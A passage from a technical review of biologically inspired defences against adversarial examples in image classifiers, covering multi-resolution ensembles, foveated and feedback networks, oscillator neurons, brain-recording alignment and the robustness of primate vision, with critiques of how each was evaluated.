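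The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. The program kept every pixel value within 8/255 of the round's starting picture, when the limit should have applied to the difference from the original. The perturbation could therefore grow by another 8/255 in every round. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, well over half the range from darkest to brightest. In one of his examples, a perturbation of 83/255 is plainly visible.

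Jie Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the paper's senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. Tramèr had also led the study that broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, so even experienced researchers can make this kind of mistake. A separate check of the largest change in the finished images would have caught it. The figures of 10.9% and 13.6% come from the corrected attack. The correction restored only a small part of the robustness that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed for the defence.

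Fort considers the remaining robustness meaningful. He ran his own attacks within the 8/255 limit on a stronger CIFAR-100 model that uses all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20%. He describes the model Zhang and colleagues attacked as a quick demonstration. His figure could be higher than their 13.6% because his model was stronger or because his attack, which he describes in little detail, was weaker. An accuracy of 20% is less than half of both the original claim for CIFAR-100 and the best result from an adversarially trained network.

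### Why human-looking attacks were weak evidence

Besides the benchmark scores, the evidence for the defence included attacks that changed images in recognisable ways, rather than adding what looks like noise, as attacks on an ordinary classifier do. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked CIFAR-100 images with 400 plain gradient steps and a perturbation budget of up to 128/255. The attack turned a pear into two apples by adding a dividing edge, a cloud into the snow on a mountain, and an elephant into a green, spiky dinosaur. Starting from a uniform grey square, the same procedure produced recognisable images of the target classes. It produced noise when applied to an ordinary ResNet-152, and only suggestive patterns when applied to a leading adversarially trained network.

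They proposed that a model is adversarially robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The multi-resolution defence is itself a counterexample, since its gradients look meaningful but its robust accuracy is low. The idea is attractive because adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that resemble objects, but that is evidence that robustness leads to meaningful gradients, not the reverse.

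A picture of an attack shows only what one search procedure found, which may not be the worst perturbation within the budget. If the gradients are masked, a simple attack can miss the fine, noise-like perturbations that would fool the classifier and find only coarse ones that resemble objects. The demonstrations also allowed changes up to 16 times the standard budget. At that size the attacker can redraw much of the picture, so a successful attack is little evidence of what happens at 8/255.

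Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments on undefended CLIP models show where the human-looking patterns may come from. They altered a picture to make CLIP match it to a text description, and a plain attack produced noise. Some structure appeared when they added random noise to the picture during the search, and recognisable buildings emerged when they added random shifts as well. Building the perturbation from many resolutions at once produced a clear image. The defence also builds noise, shifts and multiple resolutions into its classifier, so attacks on it could look like pictures whether or not it is robust.

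Some of these perturbations also fooled other undefended models. A change of 30/255 to a photograph of a sea turtle, computed on open versions of CLIP, made GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus describe a cannon, although Gemini Advanced still described a turtle. Ordinary models evidently respond to meaningful patterns as well as to noise, and the attack method determines which of the two is visible in the perturbation.

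In his reply, Fort goes further and suggests that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because the altered picture does look like the new class. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two CIFAR-100 pictures altered within the standard perturbation limit and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model had.

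This is a fair criticism of the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a person sees, particularly in blurry images of 32 by 32 pixels. But two selected pictures can't show how often this happens, and choosing from a short list of answers makes people more likely to agree with the model. It would also have to happen very often to explain the defence's losses, since on Fort's figures the model may lose more than 40 points of accuracy under attack. A different network keeps 42.67% accuracy on the same dataset at the same budget, so many of these pictures must still contain enough information to identify the original class.

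### An independent reproduction

Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zürich, rebuilt the design from the original paper and switched to the released code when it became available. Using the rebuilt version, Jabary confirmed that some settings matter little. For example, changing the last step of CrossMax from the second-highest score to the third-highest altered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 0.1 points.

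Jabary then compared all eight combinations of three training options: the noisy augmentation, random shuffling of the resolution order, and light adversarial training with FGSM. Shuffling, which was in the released code but not in the paper, lowered robustness on its own. All three together consistently gave the best results. The combined prediction also did better than the network's last layer in all the harder tests.

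This comparison covered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the main evaluation that followed covered only CIFAR-10, because the model needed GPUs with at least 80 GB of memory and few were available. Jabary attacked the model with FGSM, PGD and visible geometric patterns laid over the image, but did not design an attack for CrossMax, so the results probably overstate the defence's robustness. Even so, Jabary concluded that the approach could not provide "zero-cost robustness" without adversarial training.

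## Networks with foveated glimpses or feedback

The multi-resolution design stacks its copies of an image and classifies them in a single pass. Eyes instead take in a scene as a series of glimpses, and the visual cortex has many feedback connections from later areas to earlier ones. Several teams have built classifiers that imitate one of these features. These networks are hard to attack properly because the attacker has to follow the gradient through every glimpse or round of processing. As with the object-and-scene network, attacking only part of the computation can make a network look more robust than it is.

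### Sampling around a fixation point

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) tested two mechanisms without adversarial training. The first imitates the retina, where the light-sensitive cones are densest at the centre and their density falls exponentially with distance from it. An ordinary network receives pixels on an even grid, whereas the retinal model resamples the picture around a fixation point before classifying it. The resampled picture is the same size as the original (320 by 320 pixels for ImageNet), so the model enlarges the area around the fixation point by repeating some pixels and compresses the outer areas by skipping many.

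During training, the model picks a random fixation point for each image. At test time, it uses five fixed points: the centre and four points that are 80 pixels from it both horizontally and vertically. A ResNet-18 classifies the five resulting versions of the image, and the model averages the scores.

The second mechanism, which Reddy and colleagues call the cortical model, imitates V1, where neurons at any one position respond to areas of several sizes. Around each fixation point, the model crops squares of 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels a side, then blurs and shrinks them all to 40 by 40. The smallest square keeps full detail but covers little of the picture, while the largest covers more than half of it at a sixth of the resolution. Each square goes through its own branch of the network, and one final layer classifies the joined features. An extra loss term trains each branch to predict the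 class on its own, so that all the scales contribute. The model also averages over five fixation points.

### What the glimpses gained

The baselines were an ordinary ResNet and a ResNet that averages its scores over five plain crops. On unaltered ImageNet images, the retinal model was the most accurate at 62.90%, compared with 59.46% and 61.28% for the baselines and 56.32% for the cortical model.

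Under attack, both models usually beat the better baseline by up to about 30 points at ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), but gained little or nothing at larger budgets. Most of these tests used ImageNet10, which has ten hand-picked, visually distinct classes such as giant panda and king crab. In one ImageNet10 test, an attack counted as successful only if it pushed the correct class out of the top three. Even then, the retinal model's accuracy was only 60.0% at 0.01, 23.6% at 0.02 and 1.4% at 0.05, while random guessing would put the correct class in the top three 30% of the time.

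On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of both models fell to about 0% at a budget of 0.05. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 31.26% under the same attack. No budgets between 0.01 and 0.05 were tested, so there is no result at the usual 8/255 (0.031).

The attack was sound in important respects. It differentiated through the resampling and all five glimpses, so the attacker could target the averaged score directly. Reddy and colleagues kept the fixation points constant in nearly all tests, which removed the problem of randomness. In one experiment with random points, they averaged the gradient over five draws. However, most attacks took only five PGD steps, and the CIFAR-10 attacks never took more. On ImageNet10, the models' lead over the baselines stayed about the same with 20 steps.

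Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the gains, because white-box attacks were much stronger than transferred ones, as expected when gradients are not masked. At a budget of 0.005, the retinal model was 56.1% accurate under a targeted white-box attack and 93.3% accurate on examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet. The retinal model's 81% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is little evidence of robustness, because the same attack left the ordinary ResNet with 69.2% accuracy. This attack searches for the smallest successful change, normally without a fixed budget, so it should fool an undefended network almost every time.

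Reddy and colleagues also removed parts of each mechanism. Shrinking and enlarging the picture evenly made the network less robust than the baseline, so the benefit of retinal sampling seems to come from its unevenness. They speculate that retinal sampling trains the network to use larger features. For the cortical model, blurring alone helped slightly, and using only the largest square, which is shrunk the most, helped more. Splitting an ordinary network into branches did not help. Part of the gain therefore comes from discarding fine detail, as in the networks with a V1 block. Combining the two mechanisms was no better than using one.

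They suggest that these mechanisms partly explain why primates withstand small perturbations, and that some separate mechanism detects large ones. This explanation looks incomplete, because the networks had already failed at a perturbation budget of 0.05, but when they inspected a picture of a shark, the perturbations became visible only at about 0.2 or 0.5.

### Feedback that reconstructs features

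Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, started from the hypothesis that the brain uses an internal model of the world to check its interpretation of what the eyes report. Their network, CNN-F, infers a class, reconstructs the features it would expect for that class, and corrects the original features accordingly. It works as follows:

1. The first few layers turn the picture into features h, and the remaining layers turn h into class scores. The network records which ReLU units were active and which position won in each max-pooling step. These records are the switches z.
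2. The network runs backwards from the class scores. Each layer ℓ generates the features of the layer below it:

   g(ℓ−1) = Wᵀ(ℓ) · (z(ℓ) ⊙ g(ℓ))

Wᵀ is the transpose of the forward weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so only switched-on units contribute.
3. The original features move part of the way towards the reconstruction: h ← h + η(g − h).
4. The forward pass restarts from the new h, and each later layer receives a similar correction. Where a generated feature is negative, the activation function reverses the sign of the forward feature before applying ReLU.
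5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The answer comes from the last round or the average of all rounds.

The aim is self-consistency, meaning that the class, the switches and the features are each the most probable given the other two. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the modified forward pass computes the class probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the generative model. They assume, among other things, that all classes are equally common and that the generated features always have the same ℓ2 norm, which the network enforces by rescaling them.

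In practice the network stops after a few rounds, whether or not it has reached agreement. The CIFAR-10 version used two rounds with η = 0.1, which would move the features only 19% of the way towards a fixed reconstruction.

The reconstruction also depends on the network's first guess. If an attack makes that guess wrong, the feedback could pull the features towards the wrong class. Huang and colleagues therefore feed back the scores of all the classes instead of only the highest-scoring one, which preserves some of the uncertainty.

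Without adversarial training, CNN-F was more robust than an ordinary network to FGSM and 40-step PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. Training with more rounds of feedback increased the gain. The CIFAR-10 experiments added adversarial training and used a small wide residual network, WRN-40-2. One of the attacks, SPSA, estimates the gradient from changes in the loss under random perturbations, so it doesn't need backpropagation.

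| Accuracy in % (CIFAR-10, budget 8/255) | Ordinary network | CNN-F, last round | CNN-F, average of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 79.09 | 78.68 | 80.27 |
| PGD on the first forward pass | 42.31 | 48.90 | 48.72 |
| PGD through all rounds | 42.31 | 49.35 | 55.02 |
| SPSA on the first forward pass | 66.61 | 68.75 | 71.56 |
| SPSA on the final answer | 66.61 | 51.46 | 58.83 |
| Transfer from the ordinary network | – | 66.19 | 67.09 |

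Feedback added about 6.5 points, going by the lowest figure in each column. The gain on Fashion-MNIST with adversarial training was at most 2.5 points.

### Why the CNN-F figures are probably too high

PGD was more effective against CNN-F when it attacked the first pass's answer than when it attacked the classifier's actual answer, which should be the better target. The classifier either discards the first pass's answer or averages it with others. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to two difficulties in attacking the actual answer. The modified activation and pooling functions have no exact derivative, so the attack has to approximate it, and running the gradient back through all the rounds makes the network several times deeper.

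Both reasons are familiar causes of gradient masking, and the SPSA results also suggest it. Switching SPSA from the first pass to the final answer lowered the last-round version's accuracy by 17 points. The same switch did not make PGD any stronger. SPSA was 24 points weaker than PGD on the ordinary network but only two points weaker on CNN-F's final answer. An attacker with accurate gradients for the final answer would probably do considerably better than either attack.

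A variant that reconstructed features from an earlier layer showed clearer evidence of gradient masking. With averaged rounds, its accuracy was 67.44% under PGD through all rounds but 64.85% under transferred examples. Athalye and colleagues list transferred attacks that outperform white-box ones as a sign of masking. PGD on the first pass reduced the variant's accuracy to 45.61%.

Huang and colleagues were right to report the lowest figure, but it is the lowest average for any single attack, and combining their attacks might give a lower one. They also suggest tuning the network for the full attack when the attacker can't access the internal rounds. This protection disappears in the white-box setting, where the attacker can compute every round.

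CNN-F and the ordinary network were also trained differently. CNN-F learned from clean and adversarial images, with an extra loss that pulled the reconstructed features of an attacked image towards those of the clean one. The ordinary network had standard adversarial training. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra loss rather than the feedback.

### A separate reconstruction for each class

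Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Denoised Internal Models*, used reconstruction without repeated rounds. Their inspiration was engram cells, neurons that respond only to a specific memory or concept. A first network removes noise from the picture. The cleaned picture D(x) then goes to ten autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, one for each digit in MNIST. Each autoencoder learns to reproduce its own digit and to return a black picture for any other. The classifier chooses the digit i with the brightest output relative to the input:

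score of digit i = ‖Fᵢ(D(x))‖₁ / ‖D(x)‖₁

Liu and colleagues ran 42 attacks on this model. Its accuracy was 85% under ℓ∞ PGD at a budget of 0.3, but only 9% under an attack that follows the boundary between classes, and 8% under all the ℓ∞ attacks together. A second version, which rounds every pixel to black or white before and after the noise removal, kept 78% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attacks. Its lowest accuracy in any norm was 45%, under ℓ2 attacks. An adversarially trained network kept 93% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained to resist, but its lowest accuracy was 2%, under attacks that change only a few pixels.

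Most of the gain against ℓ∞ attacks seems to come from the rounding. Rounding the input of an ordinary network raised its accuracy under the same attacks from 0% to 69%. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one across the midpoint. This wouldn't work for colour photographs, which have many intermediate values. Rounding also removes the gradient, so high accuracy under gradient-based attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

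The separate autoencoders contributed little. A version with a single internal model behind the noise remover kept 65% accuracy under the ℓ2 attacks, compared with 66% for the full design without rounding.

### Neurons that synchronise

The most ambitious recent claim for repeated processing builds on a network from Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. The Kuramoto model describes how connected oscillators, such as fireflies that flash in rhythm, fall into step. If θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, its rate of change is

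dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The first term is the oscillator's own speed. The second pulls the oscillator towards the phase of oscillator j if Jᵢⱼ is positive and pushes it away if Jᵢⱼ is negative.

Miyato and colleagues replaced ordinary neurons with a version of this model, called AKOrN. Each neuron is an arrow xᵢ of length 1 in N dimensions. With N = 2, it is like the hand of a clock. One update is

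xᵢ ← normalise( xᵢ + γ · [ Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ) ] )

Ωᵢ makes the arrow rotate by itself, cᵢ is the input from the image or the previous layer, and the trained weights Jᵢⱼ connect the arrow to other arrows. Proj keeps only the part of the combined pull that can turn the arrow, and the final step restores its length to 1. After several updates, a readout stage combines the arrows and measures the lengths of the results. These lengths depend only on the arrows' relative directions, since rotating all the arrows together leaves them unchanged.

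With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a convolutional AKOrN had 88.91% accuracy on clean images and 58.91% under AutoAttack with expectation over transformation (EOT), with perturbations of up to 8/255. A version with attention in its last block had 91.23% accuracy on clean images and 51.56% under the same attack. Miyato and colleagues conclude that the network is robust by design.

The intuitive explanation is that neighbouring arrows pull a disturbed one back into line. This correction works when a perturbation affects only a few arrows. But an ℓ∞ attacker can alter every pixel at once and turn a whole neighbourhood in the same direction, and the coupling would then help hold the arrows in the wrong position.

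Earlier work gives another reason for caution. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) tested a different kind of oscillating neuron and found it more robust than a standard spiking neuron. It attributes the gain to gradients so steep that they vanish or explode, which makes the attacks less effective. AKOrN uses different equations, so this explanation may not apply to it.

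### Oscillatory predictive learning

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) added a pretraining stage to AKOrN and called the result Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). In the first stage, the network receives differently altered views of the same unlabelled picture and learns to predict the features of one view from those of another. The weights of a second copy of the network are a slow running average of the first one's weights. The second stage trains this copy to classify labelled images in the ordinary way. The main model has three blocks with three updates each, and its arrows start in random directions.

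On CIFAR-10, Habibi and colleagues report 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points over five trained models. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 50.44%. Both robust accuracies exceed the best RobustBench results for adversarially trained networks, although the tests differ. They estimate that training their model took 358 times less computation than training a leading adversarially trained model.

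The ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of the oscillators and the pretraining.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04 | 0.17 |
| AKOrN | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| AKOrN with predictive pretraining (OPL) | 86.81 | 76.63 |

The evaluation was thorough by the standards of this literature. The figures above come from the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which differentiated through the full network, including all nine updates, and averaged each gradient over 20 random starting states. A separate PGD test used up to 100 steps, with five restarts and five random draws per step. Accuracy in that test fell from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100.

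However, when Habibi and colleagues tested OPL on adversarial examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 70.59%, six points below the headline white-box result. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, transferred examples also reduced accuracy more than PGD did, to 78.52% rather than 82.11%. As with the CNN-F variant, these results suggest that the gradients are somewhat misleading.

Robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%, which is below the best adversarially trained networks. Combining the two kinds of attack would probably lower it further. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure. They also cite the Square Attack result of 81.81% as evidence against gradient masking, but Square Attack works poorly on random models, as the ensembles with denoising front ends showed.

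Randomness alone doesn't explain OPL's measured robustness, since a version with the random starting states switched off scored 76.81%. The standard AutoAttack suite is suitable for this version, and random outputs would no longer interfere with its Square Attack. Running the full suite on this version would be more informative than the published test.

The robustness is also very sensitive to the settings. With N = 4 instead of 2, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional arrows are so tightly coupled that individual features can't follow an adversarial perturbation, while four dimensions leave them free to do so. Alternatively, the attack may find usable gradients only when N = 4. Transferring adversarial examples from the four-dimensional network to the two-dimensional one would help distinguish these explanations,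 because the networks are so similar.

In their longer list of training runs, two runs with N = 2 have the same listed settings, but one has 75.85% robust accuracy and the other 30.13%. One of the entries may be wrong. If both are correct, the training is much less reliable than the small spread over the five main models suggests.

OPL does seem to handle ordinary image corruption better than AKOrN. On CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, it averaged 82.61% accuracy to AKOrN's 80.69%, and it scored higher on every kind. All the OPL results come from Habibi and colleagues' own tests on small images. They have released their code, so other researchers can attack the network without rebuilding it.

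## Ordinary networks trained to match brain recordings

Some experiments train a network with an ordinary architecture to match brain activity, rather than building in a mechanism from the brain as the V1 front ends and oscillator networks do. During training, an extra loss pulls the network's internal activity towards recordings from an animal or person looking at pictures. The finished classifier doesn't use the recordings and has no added noise or feedback loop to obstruct an attacker, so the experiments test fairly directly whether resembling the brain makes a network robust. The gains so far are small, and training on scrambled recordings sometimes produces part of them.

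### The combined loss

In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) add one alignment term per brain area to the usual classification loss:

L_total = L_class + Σ λ_area · L_align(area)

Each λ sets the influence of one area, and setting every λ to zero gives ordinary training. Here the classification loss uses CIFAR-100, and the alignment losses use the pictures that monkeys saw during the recordings.

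A network layer and a brain area have different numbers of units, and no unit corresponds to a particular neuron, so the training program can't simply subtract one set of activities from the other. A 2019 experiment with mice compared the similarities between pictures instead. If rᵢ lists the neurons' responses to picture i, the cosine similarity of pictures i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖)

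Suppose three neurons respond to one picture with strengths (3, 1, 0), to a second with (6, 2, 0) and to a third with (0, 0, 5). The first two pictures have a similarity of 1, because their responses differ only in overall strength, and the third has a similarity of 0 to both. These values form a table, and the same calculation on a network layer gives a second one. The alignment loss is the average squared difference between the two tables, so the layer can use any features that reproduce the similarities.

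A second method adds a small readout that predicts the recorded responses from the network's features. If the readout has few layers, the features have to contain most of the relevant information.

### Mouse and monkey recordings

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested one network of each kind in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. The first was a ResNet-18 for greyscale CIFAR-10 images, trained to match similarities from mouse V1. The second was a VGG19, an older convolutional network, trained on greyscale Tiny ImageNet images and on predicting responses in monkey V1. For each test image, the researchers ran several attacks and kept the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that produced a randomly chosen wrong class.

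The perturbation size at which half the attacks succeeded rose from 1.25/255 to 2.89/255 with the mouse data, and from 1.84/255 to 2.46/255 with the monkey data. Both networks were slightly less accurate on clean images. The mouse result is a clear improvement, but the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 is about three standard deviations above the average perturbation that the network trained with mouse data could withstand. An attacker who accepts any wrong class would need an even smaller perturbation.

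The main comparison was with networks trained without recordings, so it can't separate the effect of the brain data from the effect of a second task. Shuffled recordings, which pair each picture with the response to a different picture, can help separate the two. According to Jain and colleagues, a 2020 study by Federer and colleagues found that monkey V1 data improved accuracy and resistance to wrong training labels, but so did shuffled data and random numbers with similar statistics.

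V1 responds to simple local features such as edges, so later visual areas may be more useful to match. The main route for recognising objects runs from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In 2022, Dapello and colleagues, who had earlier built VOneNet, trained the late layers of the CORnet-S network to match recordings from monkey IT. They used centred kernel alignment, another measure that compares patterns of similarity between images. The network became more robust to white-box attacks, and its behaviour became more like people's.

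Jain and colleagues aligned three stages of a smaller network, CORnet-Z, with V1, V4 and IT at once. They had recordings from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. They compared three alignment losses, with ten training runs each:

- Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) passes both sets of activity through small networks and maximises the correlation between the outputs.
- InfoNCE makes the network's features for a picture more similar to the brain's response to that picture than to its responses to others.
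- VICReg pulls matching pairs together, while keeping the features varied and limiting overlap between them.

The tests covered 19 kinds of image corruption but no adversarial attacks. With all three areas aligned, VICReg gave a significant gain over ordinary training on four corruptions (contrast, saturation, fog and frost), InfoNCE on one and DCCA on none. The network also reached only about 45% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images.

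Shuffling the recordings greatly reduced robustness with DCCA, reduced it on nine corruptions with VICReg, and made no difference with InfoNCE. Networks trained using DCCA were much more robust with real recordings than with shuffled ones, but not significantly more robust than networks given ordinary training. The mismatched recordings must therefore have done harm, so a shuffled control isn't enough by itself to show that real recordings help. Only VICReg with real recordings beat both ordinary training and shuffled recordings on several corruptions.

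### Human EEG and brain scans

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, so it doesn't require surgery. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, used EEG from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs. They trained ResNet-50 networks to classify the photographs and predict the signal at 17 electrodes over one second. Their loss also adjusts the balance between the two tasks:

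L = L_EEG / (2δ₁²) + L_class / (2δ₂²) + log δ₁ + log δ₂

Training adjusts δ₁ and δ₂ along with the network's weights. The logarithms keep both values from growing very large, which would shrink the two losses without improving performance on either task.

The best of 24 ways of connecting the EEG predictor to the classifier raised accuracy by 8.0 percentage points under ℓ2 PGD, 4.4 under ℓ∞ PGD and 7.6 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, averaged over several attack budgets. A connection that used only the last block of the ResNet raised accuracy by between 1 and 2 points.

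Guo and colleagues describe their largest ℓ2 PGD budget, 1.0, as high. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size changes each value by only about 0.0026, or two-thirds of one step on an 8-bit brightness scale.

Networks that predicted the EEG better also gained more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 for the signal about 90 to 140 milliseconds after a picture appeared. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the team chose the time window that gave the highest correlation. Training on shuffled or random EEG also improved robustness, though less than training on the real recordings.

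Functional MRI scans, which track blood flow as a sign of neural activity, have given cleaner results. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) aligned each network's last layer before the class scores with scans of one of seven areas along the human object-recognition route. They tested the networks on 50 ImageNet classes using ℓ∞ PGD attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. Networks aligned with later areas were more robust than those aligned with V1, while aligning networks with shuffled scans or random signals brought no such gain.

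This is better evidence than either the EEG or the early V1 results that the content of the recordings matters. But the controls in these studies gave conflicting results, and the experiments differ in species, recording method, network and loss. Jain and colleagues found that changing the loss alone can determine whether shuffling matters.

### Whether low spatial frequencies explain the gains

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across a picture. Low frequencies carry coarse shapes, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Li and colleagues suggest that brain data make networks robust largely by getting them to rely more on low frequencies.

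Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) had reported similar results in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*. Adversarially trained ResNets again predicted V1 responses better than ordinary ones, and they had fewer units tuned to high frequencies. The study also measured how much of the variation in a layer's responses lies along each principal component, starting with the largest. In V1, the share along component n falls roughly as n^(−α), with α close to 1. A theory by Stringer and colleagues predicts that if α is below 1, tiny changes to a picture can cause very large changes in the responses. The robust networks had a higher α than the ordinary ones, but still well below 1.

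A network can acquire this property without brain recordings. According to Guo and colleagues, Nassar and colleagues imposed a similar decay directly on small convolutional networks in 2020, and the networks became more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks.

Li and colleagues used two tests to measure which image frequencies a network relies on. In the first, they found the frequency below which half the energy of each minimal adversarial perturbation lay. In the second, they combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another and adjusted the cutoff frequency until the network chose the two classes equally often. In both tests, a lower frequency means the network relies more on coarse structure.

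| | Mouse V1: ordinary | Mouse V1: aligned | Monkey V1: ordinary | Monkey V1: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation for 50% attack success | 1.25/255 | 2.89/255 | 1.84/255 | 2.46/255 |
| Half-energy frequency of perturbations | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| Dividing line in hybrid images | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |

Training on the mouse data produced both the larger shift and the larger gain in robustness. Mice have much coarser vision than monkeys. At the image sizes used in the recordings, a typical mouse V1 neuron responds best to about 2.7 cycles per image, compared with 16.3 for a monkey neuron. The two networks and datasets differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is some evidence against the idea that robustness comes from resembling primates.

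Robust models from RobustBench also relied more on low frequencies than ordinary ones. To test this directly, Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18. The blur improved resistance to attacks and corruptions, but accuracy on corrupted images fell again when the blur was too strong.

Shao and colleagues agree that the shift occurs but doubt that it is the main cause. They note that this blur also keeps some middle frequencies, including a band of 28 to 56 cycles per image that earlier research had found critical for human object recognition. Across their brain-aligned networks and controls, the gain in robustness had a correlation of 0.98 with reliance on this band, compared with 0.87 for reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image.

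They then trained networks to rely on chosen frequencies, without using brain data. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they randomised the phases outside the chosen band. This destroys the structure at those frequencies but keeps their energy, so the network can learn only from the chosen band in those pictures.

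Training networks towards the middle frequency band made them less robust, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. Training towards both the middle and low bands also lowered robustness. Training towards low frequencies alone helped slightly or not at all, although it shifted frequency reliance much further than brain alignment had. If that shift were the main reason brain alignment improved robustness, training towards low frequencies should have improved it at least as much.

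This is a stronger test than a correlation, but it doesn't fully settle the dispute. Changing the training pictures is different from building a blur into the network. Shao and colleagues object that a blur layer also changes the gradients used in training and white-box attacks, which makes its effect hard to interpret. This objection is only partly convincing, because a fixed blur is linear and passes exact gradients to the attacker. They also didn't test networks aligned with mouse V1, where the frequency shift was largest. Low frequencies could explain much of the mouse result but only a little of the human one.

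Shao and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of categories matters more. In their brain-aligned networks, each category's features form a more compact group that is easier to separate from the others. They had earlier achieved a similar benefit by copying only the coarse geometry of the human responses.

### How robust primate vision is

All these experiments assume that primate vision is robust. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tested this assumption by altering pictures of human faces, monkey faces and noise to look like they belonged to another category. They recorded from face-selective neurons in the IT cortex of two monkeys and gave people online ample time to classify the same pictures.

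Some alterations blended the picture with one from the target category or used a network that translates between categories. Others used a network fitted to the responses of 22 monkey neurons, which gave the attacker gradients from an approximate model of the brain. With the largest allowed change to the image, the best method using the fitted network led people to label 64% of the altered human faces as monkeys. The best method for the monkeys' neurons succeeded on only 21%.

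Yuan and colleagues measured each change by its mean squared error, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The square root of this error gives the typical change to a pixel in brightness steps. The table compares people, using the method that was most effective on them, with 14 ordinary networks, using adversarial images made specifically for those networks.

| Category change | People: error for 50% success | People: typical change | Networks: error for 50% success | Networks: typical change |
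|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 750 | 27 steps | 2.1 | 1.4 steps |
| Monkey face to human face | 550 | 23 steps | 4.3 | 2.1 steps |
| Noise to human face | 70 | 8 steps | 5,310 | 73 steps |

Yuan and colleagues report that, for the two changes between kinds of face, people tolerated over 100 times more change. This ratio compares squared errors, and it is about 11 to 19 when measured in brightness steps. The changes that fooled people half the time were far larger than the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, since a perturbation within that budget has a squared error of at most 64.

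Noise reversed the result, but this comparison is less reliable. The figure of 70 for people is an extrapolation with a confidence interval of 10 to 140. People readily see faces in random patterns, and they had been told to look for them. The networks also had a harder test, because "human face" had to outscore 1,000 other classes.

Adversarial images made for the networks had almost no effect on people or on monkey neurons, even at the largest perturbation budget. Such images partly fooled people in the 2018 tests, but those people saw each picture so briefly that they were right only around 65% of the time on unaltered pictures when choosing between two options.

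The thresholds measured for people are upper bounds, as is robust accuracy measured under attack. An attacker can compute exact gradients for a network but has only a rough model of a brain, so a better attack might fool people with smaller changes. On current evidence, primate vision is much more robust than ordinary networks to known attacks, but its true limit is unknown.

### Robustness without human-like categories

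If resembling the brain made networks robust, we might expect robust networks to resemble the brain. Kong and colleagues' V1 results fit this idea, but results for later areas do not. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) compared networks with recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys. For each pair of categories, they found the direction in the responses that best separates the two categories and measured how far the response to each picture lies along it. They then correlated these positions between two brains, or between a brain and a network.

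The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. Ordinary networks had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys, and adversarially trained networks 0.27. The adversarially trained networks correlated strongly with each other (0.69), so they seem to have converged on a solution that differs from the monkeys'.

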